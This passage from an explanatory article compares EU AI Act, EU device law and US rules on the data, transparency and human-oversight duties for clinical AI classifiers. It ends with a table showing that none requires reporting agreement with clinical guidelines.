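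Providers must also examine their data for biases and gaps, and state their assumptions about what the data measure. This last duty could be the most valuable. It would have required the developers of the cost-based algorithm to state that they used spending as a measure of the need for care, and a reviewer might then have asked whether spending reflected need equally well for Black and White patients.

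Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use it, such as hospitals) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups and describe the training and test data. If the system can provide information that explains its output, the instructions must describe that capability. The Act does not prescribe SHAP, heat maps or any other method, so an opaque classifier can comply if users have enough information to interpret the result.

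Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They should understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and be able to ignore, override or stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest safeguard, given that even very experienced radiologists misjudged most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. A provider that took the article seriously would test whether doctors overrule its product's mistakes.

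Patients get less from the Act than hospitals do. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, but only if the decision was made using a high-risk system on a separate list. That list includes software for triaging emergency patients, but not every classifier that is a medical device.

These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but a 2026 amendment moved the date to 2 August 2028. Products already on sale by then will generally be exempt unless their developers change the design significantly, so hospitals may use classifiers without this documentation well into the 2030s.

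European device law still applies in the meantime. Manufacturers must evaluate the clinical evidence for a product, tell users its intended purpose, target patients, performance and remaining risks, and monitor it after sale. A classifier with poor evidence can therefore fail these requirements before 2028, but device law has no equivalent of Article 10's detailed rules on training data.

### How the rules compare

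The table sets these rules against what the doctor wanted to know about the sepsis alert.

| Rule | What is the output based on? | Does it fit clinical guidelines? | Do the data suit this patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures Act exemption, with FDA advice | Professional must be able to review the basis; plain-language logic recommended | Date or version of any guideline used, recommended | Description of patients, study results and untested groups, recommended |
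| HTI-1 label (ends 28 December 2026) | General description of the tool, no reasons for one patient | No measure of agreement | Training data, validation and performance |
| US nondiscrimination rule | Hospital must look for inputs such as race, sex and age | No duty to compare, but covers formulas that guidelines recommend | No duty on developers to describe data |
| EU device law (in force) | Instructions for safe use, no specific duty to explain an output | Clinical evidence judged against current medical practice | Target patients and performance |
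| EU AI Act (devices from 2 August 2028) | Enough information to interpret the output | No measure of agreement | Representative data, and results for groups where appropriate |

The rules are weakest in the middle column, on agreement with guidelines. None of them makes a developer report how often its classifier agrees with a guideline, or what happens to patients when the two disagree. The FDA advises developers to identify the guideline's version, but a tool can cite the 2026 sepsis guidelines correctly and still alert staff to the wrong patients. A hospital that wants to know how often a classifier agrees with a guideline will have to ask for that figure in its contract or measure it on its own records.
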